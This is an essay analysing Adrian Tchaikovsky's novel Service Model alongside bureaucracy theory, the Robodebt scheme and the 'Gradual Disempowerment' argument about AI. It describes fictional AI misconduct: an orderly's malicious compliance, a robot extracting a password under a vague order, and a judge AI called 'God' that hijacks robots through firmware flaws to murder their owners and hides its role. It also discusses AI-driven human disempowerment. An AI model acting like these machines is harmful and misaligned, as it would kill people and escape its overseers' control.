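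Doctor Washburn, the only human administrator, keeps the art and the good food for himself. He makes Uncharles his valet and insists that Uncharles call him "Master". His robot orderlies obey him to the letter. When he snaps, "Tell me they haven't got out", the orderly Adam replies that they have not got out, "with malicious compliance", which means obeying an order exactly while knowing that the result will harm the person who gave it. Adam follows the literal wording, which tells him to say that they haven't got out rather than to report whether they have.

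His worst order is the one that tells Uncharles to "be proactive". Robotics Through Science Fiction's *How Much Initiative Should a Service Robot Have?* (2024) uses the novel to introduce a scale of four levels:

1. The robot runs fixed routines with no awareness of how they serve its task.
2. It chooses the routine that best suits its current task.
3. It generates new tasks in order to reach a broader goal.
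4. It changes the goals themselves to fit the spirit of its mission.

In the manor, Charles could think of better ways to work but had no task that let him propose them. Washburn's order to "be proactive" lifts that restriction and permits at least the third level. Washburn presumably wanted a valet who would bring the tea before he asked, but the order sets no limits. When Washburn captures the Wonk and has her conscripted, Uncharles relies on the order to get the system password from Adam.

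The password reveals that the Library, an archive run by robots, has already deleted the Farm's records. No record now shows that Washburn is the director, and any human at the Farm without a post must be a conscript. The orderlies haul him off to join the other conscripts and release the Wonk.

### Authority that belongs to the office

The orderlies' principle resembles one that the German sociologist Max Weber described in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He wrote that people accept authority because of tradition, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or valid rules that give someone a position. Modern bureaucracy rests on such rules. An official's power covers a defined area and belongs to the post, so it remains when the official leaves. Officials earn their posts through qualifications, cannot sell or bequeath them, and work from written files.

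This has large advantages. A tax clerk who dies on Monday can have a successor by Friday, and the taxpayer's bill stays the same. With general rules, nobody has to issue specific instructions for each case, according to the summary of Weber that opens *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (Merton, 1940).

The Farm fits Weber's account closely. Washburn is the same man in the same building before and after the password search, but the orderlies stop obeying him because they only ever obeyed him as director. They go one step beyond Weber, in whose account an appointment makes somebody an official and the file is evidence of the appointment, because they treat the file as the appointment itself. In a human office, the staff would still remember who the boss was if a fire destroyed the personnel records.

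Tchaikovsky makes a second joke of this when Uncharles and the Wonk later reach the Library. Uncharles gets them in by invoking Washburn's name, because the records there list a pending promotion that gives Washburn temporary Grade Seven privileges. Washburn is one institution's prisoner, but according to another he holds the grade that Diagnostics has spent years waiting for.

Diagnostics is a harder test of Weber's theory. He thought bureaucracies extremely durable, and argued that an occupying army could keep a conquered country's administration running just by replacing the people at the top. The robots at Diagnostics are durable in this way, but Weber assumed someone would be there to make the replacements. He also held that the top of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic, because it is occupied by a monarch or elected minister who owes the position to something other than the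 office's own rules of appointment. Diagnostics no longer has anyone in that role. It has rules about what a Grade Seven may approve but, as far as the plot shows, no way to create a new one.

Irimia and Foster recall the political theorist Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody". Arendt was writing about offices full of people whom no one could hold responsible, whereas Diagnostics literally has nobody in charge.

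### Twenty-two tickets

Late in *Service Model*, Uncharles and the Wonk come to a ruined civic building where 22 robots sit in a waiting room with numbered tickets. The tickets let the robots sit down without losing their places and stop pushy ones from going first. But somebody has to call the next number, and nobody has done so for decades, so the robots are still waiting in order. The Wonk smashes the ticket dispenser and goes through with Uncharles to the judge, who turns out to be active but not seeing anyone.

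In a 1940 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton used the term "displacement of goals" for rules outliving their use in this way. A bureaucracy needs officials who behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. Over time they come to treat the rules as absolute rather than as means to a purpose. They then adapt badly to cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, and the discipline that makes the office efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases.

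Merton's best example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone to the Little America base on an American ship with an American expedition.

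Merton's account of displaced goals explains how people change. The robots' behavior looks similar, but its causes are different. In the waiting room, holding a ticket has taken the place of seeing the judge, and Birdbot performs his whole speech to an audience that can't use it. Merton's officials overdo the rules because promotion and pensions reward caution, and because their colleagues share the habit and defend it. Robots have no pensions, and they don't need to lose sight of a purpose to behave this way, as Charles's mornings in the manor showed.

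Merton's theory therefore describes the results in these scenes better than it explains them. In the novel, the goals belonged to the humans, and the robots only carried out procedures. Once the humans were gone, the goals disappeared without any individual robot having to change.

The Balchen case may fit the robots better than it fits Merton's theory. The bureau explained that it couldn't treat Little America as American soil without deciding an international question that was outside its powers. That sounds more like House declining to delete an order than like officials forgetting what a residence rule was for. Unlike House, though, the bureau had someone above it, and Congress later made Balchen a citizen by a special act.

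### The check that Australia removed

Diagnostics fails because it requires an approval that nobody can give, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme failed after the government removed a human check. In 2015 the government announced a budget measure to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined the results.

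Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the income claimants had reported with tax office records. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the scheme used averaging, spreading the total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight of the year. The computer therefore finds A$6,500 in apparently undeclared income from her time on benefits, even though she owes nothing.

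Centrelink had matched records before, but Robodebt did it without human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Previously, staff had usually investigated a mismatch, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the claimant had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she couldn't, the system could raise a debt from the averaged figures.

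Australia's Robodebt scheme raised more than 400,000 debts. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on income averaging. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the report's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

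In both Diagnostics and Robodebt, the harmful step was automatic, while help took human effort. Diagnostics can crush a robot without a Grade Seven, but it needs a signature to repair one. Robodebt could send a demand for money without a caseworker, leaving the claimant to search for old payslips to dispute it. A designer limited to one human check would do better to put it before the crushing machine or the debt notice than before the repair.

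Having people in the process who could say no was not enough to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme still ran until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, while the computer went on averaging everyone else's income. At Diagnostics, by contrast, one undecided case stops all the others.

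Irimia and Foster worry that governments using AI will automate decisions at a speed and scale that make appeals harder. Robodebt had that effect using simple division, without AI.

Ministers and officials had designed the scheme, defended it and kept it going, however, so it was not rule by Nobody, and Holmes could question them. Her commission heard more than a hundred witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its report has a sealed chapter that recommends referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An inquiry into Diagnostics could interview the robots in the queue and perhaps the retired Grade Sevens, if any were still alive.

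## A library that sorts its records into zeros and ones

Diagnostics and the ticketed waiting room stopped working because approvals and announcements no longer arrived. The Central Library Archive keeps running because its robot librarians go out and collect what they need. The Archive is a fortress in a mountainside, meant to preserve all knowledge. In *Strange Horizons*, Gautam Bhatia compares it to the project of Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who prepares for the fall of a galactic empire. The librarians diligently follow their rules, and they have sorted the entire collection into a very long run of zeros followed by a very long run of ones.

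### One copy of everything

Uncharles first meets the librarians at Diagnostics, just after the Wonk drags him off the conveyor. The librarians, robots in white robes, burst through the wall on four-legged platforms and wreck the crushing machine. According to SuperSummary, they declare the destruction of information an inexcusable crime. The blog post *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* praises their "Lorem Ipsum robes", a reference to the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Much like what the librarians are guarding, it looks like writing but has no meaning.

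Inside the mountain, copyists transcribe incoming material across a "data gap", a break in the electronic connection that keeps contamination out. Real organizations isolate sensitive computers for the same reason. The Archive also forbids duplicates, so the librarians delete each original after copying it, which is how the Farm lost the files that made Washburn its director. They also burn books. The Chief Librarian's offer to preserve Uncharles's experiences includes deleting Uncharles.

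A rule against duplicates can be sensible. Many computer storage systems save space by storing identical blocks of data only once and keeping a list of the blocks that make up each file. But they remove duplicates only within the system, and careful owners keep a backup elsewhere. The librarians remove every copy outside the mountain, so nobody can repair a mistake made inside it.

### What sorting does to a message

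Uncharles and the Wonk discover the mistake when the Archive's contents appear on a screen. Computers store everything as zeros and ones, and the librarians have filed all the zeros first, then all the ones.

The word "HI" shows what this sorting does. In the standard code for text, "H" is 01001000 and "I" is 01001001, so "HI" has eleven zeros and five ones. Other short words have the same totals.

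| Word | Stored normally | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| HI | 01001000 01001001 | 00000000 00011111 |
| HE | 01001000 01000101 | 00000000 00011111 |
| AT | 01000001 01010100 | 00000000 00011111 |
| BE | 01000010 01000101 | 00000000 00011111 |

Nobody looking at the last column can tell which word went in. The number of ways to place five ones among sixteen positions is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 4,368, and all of these strings become identical when sorted. A hundred of them are pairs of capital letters, and most of the rest are gibberish. Sorting keeps every bit of "HI" but loses the order that encoded the message, leaving only the number of zeros and the number of ones.

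The loss grows with the collection. A terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive, is eight trillion bits. After sorting, all the remaining information would fit on a slip of paper as two thirteen-digit numbers, the count of zeros and the count of ones. The librarians have also sorted everything together, so the boundaries between documents are gone. The data gap no longer protects much, since a computer virus depends on the order of its bits and sorting would have destroyed it.

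The Archive's mistake was to sort pieces of information too small to mean anything. Sorting normally makes a library more useful because it leaves each book intact. Book and Film Globe's *Book Review* cites this library, which archives information down to "minimal binary units", as an example of the novel's robots carrying out tasks in ways their instructors never intended. An order to preserve every bit of information would be enough to produce this result if the librarians took "bit" in the technical sense. In Merton's terms, preserving the bits has displaced the original goal of preserving the knowledge.

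### Uncharles's argument

Uncharles can use the discovery to stop the librarians from copying and deleting him. His argument goes roughly like this.

1. The Archive must hold every piece of data, and only one copy of each.
2. It holds loose zeros and ones, which can go together in any order.
3. Uncharles's data is also a series of zeros and ones, so one possible arrangement of the loose bits is Uncharles.
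4. The Archive therefore already contains him, in countless versions.
5. The librarians have already broken their rule against duplicates, and copying him would break it again.

The Chief Librarian freezes, the inner Library shuts down, and librarians begin walking in an orderly fashion into their own furnaces.

Steps two and three are sound, provided the Archive has enough bits of each kind. The letter "A", 01000001, needs six zeros and two ones. The sorted remains of "HI" contain enough of both, with eleven zeros and five ones. If each choice of a particular bit for a particular position counts as a separate way, those sixteen bits can form an "A" in 6,652,800 ways. "Countless" is a fair description of the number of ways with a whole archive's bits.

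Step four is invalid because it treats a possible arrangement as a stored one. There are more than six million ways to make an "A" from those sixteen bits, but they can make only one "A" at a time, because a second would need a twelfth zero and there are only eleven. They can also make "HI" or "HE", but not both at once. A library that has two actual copies of a novel can lend both at the same time.

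The loose bits also lack the information that would make them Uncharles. To assemble him, somebody would need a list giving the order of the zeros and ones, and that list would be Uncharles's data. Similarly, a keyboard has all the characters needed to write any novel, but not the order in which to type them.

The Chief Librarian could therefore reply that a file isn't in the collection until someone puts its bits in order. That would defeat Uncharles's argument that the librarians have broken the rule against duplicates, which holds only if order doesn't matter. But it would also mean that the Archive contains no files, because the librarians have removed the order from everything they ever took. They would have to admit that they destroyed the collection, and so committed the crime for which they wrecked the crushing machine, on a far larger scale.

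The rule would also cause trouble if the Archive had kept its files intact. If it held both "HI" and "HISTORY", it would have "HI" twice, because the second word contains the first. An anthology causes the same problem for any poem that the library also owns separately. Applied to single bits, the rule would leave only one 0 and one 1. The librarians would need to define what counts as one piece of data, and the plot gives no sign that they have.

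Bhatia describes their goal as one copy of all data ever produced "or to be produced", and calls it logically impossible. Including future data makes the goal much harder because nobody knows which records people will create. The only way to be sure of holding them in advance is to hold every possible record, including false ones. The blog post's version of the paradox starts from this idea that if the Archive contains "all possible knowledge", it must contain multiple, conflicting versions of itself.

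### Borges's library

This part of the novel draws on Borges's *The Library of Babel* (1941), which describes a universe of hexagonal rooms lined with books. Each book has 410 pages of forty lines, with about eighty characters to a line, and uses only 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the period and the space. The shelves hold every possible combination of these symbols, which makes 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books, a number about 1.8 million digits long.

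The library's books include a detailed history of the future, the true story of each reader's death, and an accurate catalogue, along with thousands of false ones. The inhabitants are overjoyed when they learn this. Thousands set out to find their Vindications, books that would justify everything they had done, and some strangle one another on the stairs. The searchers have forgotten that a person's chance of finding his own "can be computed as zero".

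Borges's library has no duplicates either. A "librarian of genius" learns that all its books use the same symbols and that no two are identical, and he deduces that it must contain every possible book. His deduction doesn't follow, because a shelf of ten different novels also meets both conditions. Avoiding duplicates doesn't make a collection complete, although the Archive is meant to achieve both.

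It doesn't keep out near-duplicates either. When a sect called the Purifiers destroys millions of books it considers useless, the narrator takes comfort in the several hundred thousand imperfect copies of each lost volume, which differ from it by a letter or a comma. His figure is too low, since replacing any one of a book's 1,312,000 characters with any of the 24 other symbols gives more than 31 million variants. Uncharles's countless versions would likewise include many near-copies of him, each with one bit wrong.

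Borges's narrator states in a footnote the principle that Uncharles needs for his fourth step: "it suffices that a book be possible for it to exist". This is true in Borges's library, because every possible book is physically on a shelf. Uncharles applies it to an archive that holds only the material for making books.

The difference hardly matters to someone looking for a particular text. One of Borges's characters suggests finding book A by consulting book B, which gives A's location, finding B by consulting C, and so on forever. The library has so many books that an address precise enough to pick out one of them generally has to be about as long as the book. The Archive would need a similarly long list of instructions to rebuild a lost file, so readers in either place would already need nearly all the information they were looking for.

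Borges's narrator expects humanity to die out and the library to endure, "useless, incorruptible, secret". Tchaikovsky's Archive outlives its human staff but shuts down after a conversation with a robot valet.

### Robots and contradictions

Disabling a robot with a contradiction is an old device in science fiction. In Asimov's "Liar!", also from 1941, a manufacturing fault lets the robot Herbie read minds. He must obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so he tells people what they want to hear. He tells the roboticist Susan Calvin, for example, that a colleague loves her. She makes him see that lying, telling the truth and staying silent all hurt people. He collapses because the law leaves him no permitted action.

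*Star Trek* used a different kind of contradiction in "I, Mudd" (1967). Captain Kirk tells Norman, an android that coordinates thousands of others, that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says he is lying, a statement that is false if true and true if false. Norman burns out trying to resolve this, and the other androids shut down with him.

The Wonk tries several paradoxes on the librarians, including this one, and they reason their way through them. Bhatia imagines them thinking that they, too, have read "Liar!" and watched "I, Mudd". In his view, the scene builds on its predecessors as well as paying tribute to them, because the librarians eventually fall to a "more sophisticated, more powerful" contradiction. However, the joke about a machine that is ready for the paradox dates back at least to "The Green Death", a 1973 *Doctor Who* story in which the computer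 BOSS pretends to struggle with the liar paradox while it summons security.

Uncharles's argument is certainly more effective against these robots than the liar paradox, but it is hard to call it more sophisticated. Logicians still disagree about how to resolve the paradox, whereas Uncharles's argument contains an identifiable mistake. His argument works because it concerns the librarians' duties. They can file "I am lying" without deciding whether it is true, but they have to decide whether they already have Uncharles before they can file him.

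That makes the librarians' position closer to Herbie's than to Norman's, since Herbie also breaks down over what he must do. In the manor, Charles coped with two awkward orders by filing a schedule and then deleting it. The librarians normally manage similarly, by copying a record and then deleting the original. But the extra versions of Uncharles exist only as possible arrangements of the bits, so the librarians could remove them only by deleting the bits, which would also delete the collection.

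### The Wonk's objection

The Wonk has come to the Library to learn why civilization collapsed, and the librarians can't tell her. Bhatia writes that for them, knowledge means only data: dates, facts, accounts and documents. The Wonk protests, "You can't just break the world down into disarticulated facts". Bhatia compares her objection to the British historian E. H. Carr's argument in *What Is History?* (1961) that facts make sense only when somebody interprets them. For example, lists of factory closures and riots don't explain a collapse until someone works out whether one led to the other.

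The Wonk's objection would apply even to an archive in perfect order, but the sorting creates a separate problem. If the lists of factories and riots were intact, she could have interpreted them herself, as historians do with records that came without explanations. The librarians have sorted the lists into zeros and ones, which leaves her nothing to interpret.

A reader would also have been the simplest check on the Archive's work, because anyone who tried to read a document would have discovered the sorting at once. But the librarians only collect and store records. As Uncharles and the Wonk escape, they pass a chamber containing the bones of the Library's original human staff.

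## The judge called God and the collapse it explains

The Wonk gets her explanation of the collapse from a judge that calls itself God. After she and Uncharles escape from the Library, God contacts him in the wasteland, offers him work and warns him to leave the Wonk behind, and Uncharles does so. God then finds him three positions. The first is in an underground bunker that closely resembles his old manor but has no master. The second is with living humans, who have no use for a valet and try to crucify him. The third is with a king, an enormous war robot whose army soon destroys itself. Rich Horton, in Amazing Stories, calls these three wishes, which God grants in the manner of the monkey's paw.

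The Wonk has been following Uncharles all along, and they go to confront God together. They find an AI that ran the courts and speaks through a puppet judge on mechanical arms. Book and Film Globe describes it as a court robot that has decided everybody is guilty.

### God's argument

The central passage is on page 350, and Strange Horizons quotes part of it. Goodreads' *Service Model Quotes*, a collection of lines that readers have copied out, gives more. Together with the plot's other revelations, the passage forms an argument in six steps.

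1. Robots replace workers because they are cheaper and quicker, and less likely to join a union or complain.
2. Those in power still insist "that individual value is tied to production", so they regard anyone idle as a parasite living off the state.
3. Nobody provides for the people whom the robots have made obsolete. A growing part of the population has no function, livelihood or resources.
4. Society fails, leaving a few privileged people in their manors with robots to look after them.
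5. God, whose makers programmed it to do justice as they understood it, sentences these survivors to death.
6. It carries out the sentences through flaws in the robots' firmware, their built-in software. It takes over Charles during the morning shave, when he is holding a razor to his master's throat.

The second step matters most. If people's worth didn't depend on their work, the first step would leave them with plenty of goods and free time. According to the longer passage, "the introduction of robots highlights how humans treat humans".

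Bhatia relates this to Karl Marx's "reserve army of labour", the unemployed people whom employers can hire when business improves and can use as a threat to hold down other workers' wages. Bhatia writes that in *Service Model* this army is no longer just a reserve, since nobody will ever hire its members. Library Journal instead attributes the collapse to humans' dependence on robots. Dependence could be remedied by having fewer robots, whereas God's explanation would suggest sharing what the robots make.

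The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. If robots already do the work, a society that cruelly abandons most of its people could still keep running for the robots' owners, as Charles's manor did for years. Other parts of the novel fill some of this gap. One country built robot soldiers, its neighbors built their own to avoid "a robot soldier gap", and the armies are still fighting. The review in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also lists floods, plagues and famines that killed millions while the rich shut themselves away. Offices such as Diagnostics also turned out to need the officials they had retired.

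Collapse seems to have spread from one economy to the next. In a passage that Munro quotes, an AI estimates for Uncharles how people responded when a neighboring economy was failing. It says 45% did not know, 30% knew but did not think it was their problem, and 20% cheered or made money from it. The last 5% deliberately helped the collapse along and had influence far out of proportion to their numbers. In the version on Goodreads, the first group also includes people who thought the news was fake because they read only sources that suited them.

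God also has a stake in blaming humans for the collapse, and it killed some of the people who could have contradicted it.

### A murder without a rebel

The Wonk had hoped that the Protagonist Virus had led robots to rise against their owners, but God tells her that robots never became self-aware. God had also hoped that they would form their own society once the humans were gone, and they never did.

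God had the motive that Inspector Birdbot failed to find in Charles. The publisher's blurb contains a clue in its description of a robot that gets a nasty little idea "downloaded" into its programming.

### Obeying in order to harm

According to SuperSummary, God calls its actions "malicious compliance", meaning that it followed its programming to a logical extreme that its makers' values permitted. Adam, the orderly at the Farm, did the same to Washburn on a small scale.

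Charles's master shows how the same trick could work in a court, with God judging the privileged as harshly as they had judged everyone else. The master did so little that, in a line Munro quotes, being dead "should hardly make a ripple in his schedule". If everyone idle is a parasite, he was one. People like him presumably applied that rule to the unemployed and assumed that owning a manor excused them, but God makes no exception. God may instead have condemned him for living in comfort while others starved. A line on Goodreads describes people who never actively hurt anyone and "just benefited from all the bad things that had been done".

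God and Charles both know that an instruction's wording can differ from what its author wanted. When an instruction leaves room for choice, Charles looks for a way to satisfy everybody, as he did with the schedule, while God chooses the reading its makers would most object to. Charles also reports his faults to anyone who will listen, whereas God left so little trace of its part in the murder that Charles confessed to the murder himself.

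God's actions went beyond compliance. Its makers told it to do justice, but nothing in the plot suggests that they told it to break into household robots. Their values merely allowed it. Unlike Adam, who had an order to follow, God found that nothing in its programming ruled out the killings and then decided to carry them out. Another line from the novel on Goodreads reads, "Justice is a human-made thing that means what humans wish it to mean". That is a fair point about where God's values came from, but God still made the decision to impose the death sentences.

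Human workers also obey in order to cause trouble. In a work-to-rule, they follow every regulation exactly, which drastically slows the railway or the office. In God's account, a machine used this union tactic to kill the employers, who had preferred robots partly because robots would not join a union.

### Institutions that stop needing people

God blames the collapse on what powerful people believed. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how something similar could happen even if nobody held such beliefs. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its economy, governments and culture through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI, without any machine rebelling.

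Their argument begins with two reasons institutions serve people. People have some formal control over them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can strike, resign or refuse. Once AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, a firm or country that keeps humans in them falls behind its competitors. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it, but together the replacements end the need for people, who then lose much of their bargaining power.

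Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue by taxing workers' pay and spending. A general strike threatens most of its income, so ministers have to listen. If machines then come to produce most of the wealth, and workers' taxes bring in only 10 dollars of every 100, the same strike is only a nuisance. Ministers have much less reason to give way, even if they are as kind as before.

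The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich on automation can lobby for laws that favor it, and AI systems that produce much of what people read and watch can make the change seem natural. People could keep formal control while losing the means to use it.

Tchaikovsky makes part of this argument about armies. In a passage on Goodreads, he explains that a human soldier might at the worst moment turn out to have "a white feather and a conscience" and decline to shoot the prisoners. (The white feather is an old British symbol of cowardice.) Robot soldiers remove that risk. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments, which have always needed people to staff their security forces.

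Tchaikovsky's prequel story, *Human Resources*, fits their theory better than God's speech does. The firm Holring and Baselard dismisses people because software picks shares better, and most of its clients are now automated investment funds. Nobody there calls idle people parasites. Lawmakers have spent a generation cutting back the rules that protected staff. The firm is very concerned about its employees' stress, but Tim Stock, a trainee, works out that this concern ends once they stop being employees. Power doesn't protect people either, since even the managing director loses his job.

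The ending of *Human Resources* departs from the theory, because the robots there need a human to watch them. A reader commenting under the story asked why Stock couldn't watch them from Cancun. If the entire firm cannot function without him, he has more bargaining power than a striker, but he doesn't think to use it.

### Objections from ownership, loyal machines and oil

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep their influence without working. They can own shares in the machines, or vote for governments that tax the machines' owners. Most pensioners do no paid work, but democracies still pay them, partly because they vote.

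Kulveit answered this kind of objection in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He compares many of his conversations to a shell game, in which a swindler keeps moving the pea between shells. When asked what will keep the economy serving people, the other person points to the state. When asked what will keep the state serving people, they point to the voters or the culture, although AI would be changing those too. The example of pensioners doesn't settle the matter, because they live in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day.

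Another objection is that people will have AI on their side. Paul Christiano set out the idea behind it in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If humans start with most of the world's resources and have loyal AI systems, those systems can copy whatever strategy a rival uses to gain influence, and humans can keep roughly the share they began with. Christiano offered this as an assumption and listed ways it could fail. Even if it holds, it preserves shares whether or not they are fair, so a loyal adviser would only help the people in God's third step keep the little they have. Loyalty also does not remove competition, since an honest adviser might tell a factory owner that she must dismiss her staff or go bankrupt.

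Oil is the nearest thing to a historical test. A government that lives on oil money needs its citizens' taxes less, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it should also listen to its citizens less. Political scientists disagree about whether this happens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments seized control of it in the 1970s. They found that oil had held back democracy since about 1980.

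Norway complicates both accounts. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that a country's existing laws and beliefs make a large difference when new wealth arrives, which is closer to God's view than to an account based on incentives alone. But Norway still needs its people to do nearly everything besides producing oil. No country has had an economy that could run without its people, so the oil evidence can show only that the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible.

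### The Wonk behind the curtain

After Uncharles cuts the link through which God controls him, he and the Wonk have to decide what to do with God. They spare it and use a military tank to destroy only its transmitters, so it can still think and talk but can't control anyone else. This is a much more lenient verdict than God, which found everybody guilty, would have given itself. SuperSummary calls the decision a middle path between justice and revenge that gives even God the benefit of the doubt. Publishers Weekly likewise describes a quest for justice that ends in an appreciation of mercy.

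They then set up a small administration in God's old building. God gives advice, which they screen carefully, and construction robots start rebuilding so that humans can move in. The Wonk works behind a curtain so that visiting robots think their guidance comes from a powerful AI. The joke, which Horton saw coming "from a mile away", reverses *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a curtain.

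The new arrangement fixes the worst fault of the old one, in which God both passed sentence and carried it out, and nobody could refuse. Now a human has to approve its advice before any robot acts on it, so the check comes before the harm, as it needed to in Robodebt. A reviewer on the blog Meadow Party (2025) reads the novel as a comment on misplaced faith in machines that think for people, and notes that the solution needs a human to step in.

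Destroying the transmitters also improves on what God tried, because it at least changes how the system works. In his interview with Bishop, Tchaikovsky praises Ray Nayler's *The Mountain in the Sea*, in which the enslaved workers on an automated fishing ship kill their guards, but the ship's AI doesn't care about the guards and keeps the workers fishing. God made a similar mistake when it killed the privileged. The Farm's conscripts still commuted, and the queue at Diagnostics stayed where it was.

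But the new administration has some of the old faults. It depends on one person, much as Diagnostics depended on a Grade Seven official. If the Wonk falls ill, the robots in the waiting room won't send for another human, because they don't know that they need one. They also can't object to her mistakes if they think a superior machine is making the decisions. And with the curtain in place, they learn to trust any voice that sounds like a powerful AI, which is how God attracted Uncharles.

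The curtain is easier to defend as a temporary measure. These robots have spent decades waiting for instructions, and a ragged stranger without a grade might not get them to act. But the epilogue leaves open when the curtain will be taken down and who will choose the next person to sit behind it.

The economic problem is only partly solved. The robots are building homes before anybody has worked to earn them, which is the opposite of tying a person's value to production. But so few people are left that there is plenty for everyone. The old society failed when it had to decide what to do with a large population it no longer needed, and the Wonk has not faced that decision yet.

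### Preachy, disjointed or both

God explains the collapse at length and in plain terms, and some readers feel lectured. A reader on the book site BookWyrm agrees with the novel about inequality, meaningless jobs and systems that need kindness, yet finds the "didactic ending" heavy-handed. The BiblioSanctum, a review blog that gave the book 2.5 stars out of 5, calls it "a little bit preachy". The reviewer at the blog Broken Engines (2024) thinks Tchaikovsky disguises philosophical treatises as novels, with every character except Uncharles and the Wonk a sock puppet for some question. The review likens the result to *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's religious allegory of 1678, "and not in a good way". Horton finds the book "a bit tendentious" but thinks it works on the whole.

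Tchaikovsky more or less accepts that he is an activist writer. When Munro asked him about it, he replied that his beliefs end up in his books and that filtering them out would water down the writing. Sometimes, he added, "it's either write it or scream it out the window". The novelist K.J. Charles wrote in a Goodreads review that she found it cathartic to read a book so angry about outsourcing what makes people human to machines.

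A long explanation at the end also suits a book that begins as a murder mystery. God gives the closing speech that Birdbot couldn't give without the answer. This justifies explaining the murder at length more than it justifies explaining the economics, because a reader who has been through Diagnostics and the Farm has already seen what became of people nobody needed. Dawn's reviewer complains that the journey ends with "no revelation of consequence".

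Some reviewers object to the novel's structure of five parts, each modeled on a different author. The BiblioSanctum finds the parts disjointed and unevenly paced, and the podcast SFBRP judges the novel to be less than the sum of its parts. Others object to the length. Dawn's reviewer would cut the first half by 50%, and the BookWyrm reader would drop several episodes, including the Library and the robot king. Dropping the robot king would remove part of what fills the gap in God's argument, because the episode is one of the few places where the novel shows the robot armies still at war.

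K.J. Charles sees the episodic structure of *Service Model* as a strength. She compares the book to eighteenth-century satire, which was often episodic, and thinks the episodes differ enough to sustain a full novel. A reviewer at Telltale Books finds that the sections follow logically from one another and that the book doesn't preach.

The most persuasive defense of the ending, *Hugo Award Thoughts for 2025* (kitewithfish, 2025), calls it the novel's flaw and says that no ending could have matched five such different literary worlds. Tchaikovsky instead wrote a practical ending, in which he tries to put right the harm done to characters the reader has come to like. The blogger admits that this is thematically weaker than the middle of the book ("I don't care, but you might") but finds it charming.

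Most readers seem not to mind. The novel averages 4.04 out of 5 from more than 20,000 ratings on Goodreads, although people who choose to rate a book are not a random sample. The panel on *Awards Book Club final rankings and Hugo short fiction* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Incomparable, ranked it first among the year's award novels, ahead of Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, which won the Hugo.

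## Whether Uncharles understands or chooses anything

God's claim that robots never became self-aware contradicts what the Wonk has told Uncharles since they met. At Diagnostics, she tells him that he has caught the Protagonist Virus and that killing his master was his first act of free will. Uncharles tells her she is wrong and never accepts the diagnosis.

God killed the master by controlling Uncharles remotely, so the Wonk's evidence that Uncharles has a mind is the one act in which he had no say. He could still have a mind, but the killing doesn't show that he does.

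She also had reasons to want a virus. According to Publishers Weekly, she hopes to find self-aware robots and build a better society with them. The virus also gave her an excuse that protected her disguise. Munro notes that she refuses every electronic link with Uncharles for fear of infection, but as a human in a robot costume, she has nothing to link with.

God's judgment is not much more reliable. The robots never built the society it had hoped for, but that doesn't show they lack self-awareness, since a self-aware robot could still stand in a queue for years. On the road, a haulage robot that can't remember who set its route, or why, tells Uncharles, "I too crave meaning" (quoted in Strange Horizons), which God would have to treat as a figure of speech.

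### What Uncharles does not want

The best evidence that Uncharles has no mind is how little he wants. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that at several points in the book it is perfectly logical for Uncharles to let himself be destroyed, because he has no particular reason not to. A reader on BookWyrm said they had never met a protagonist so indifferent to his own survival.

Animals evolved to fear death, but nobody had a reason to build that fear into a robot valet. Its absence in Uncharles shows that his wants, if he has any, are about work. His calm on the way to the crushing machine is also open to doubt. SciFi Mind describes him as trying to convince himself that being crushed would be an appropriate fate. He wouldn't need to do that if he had no preference.

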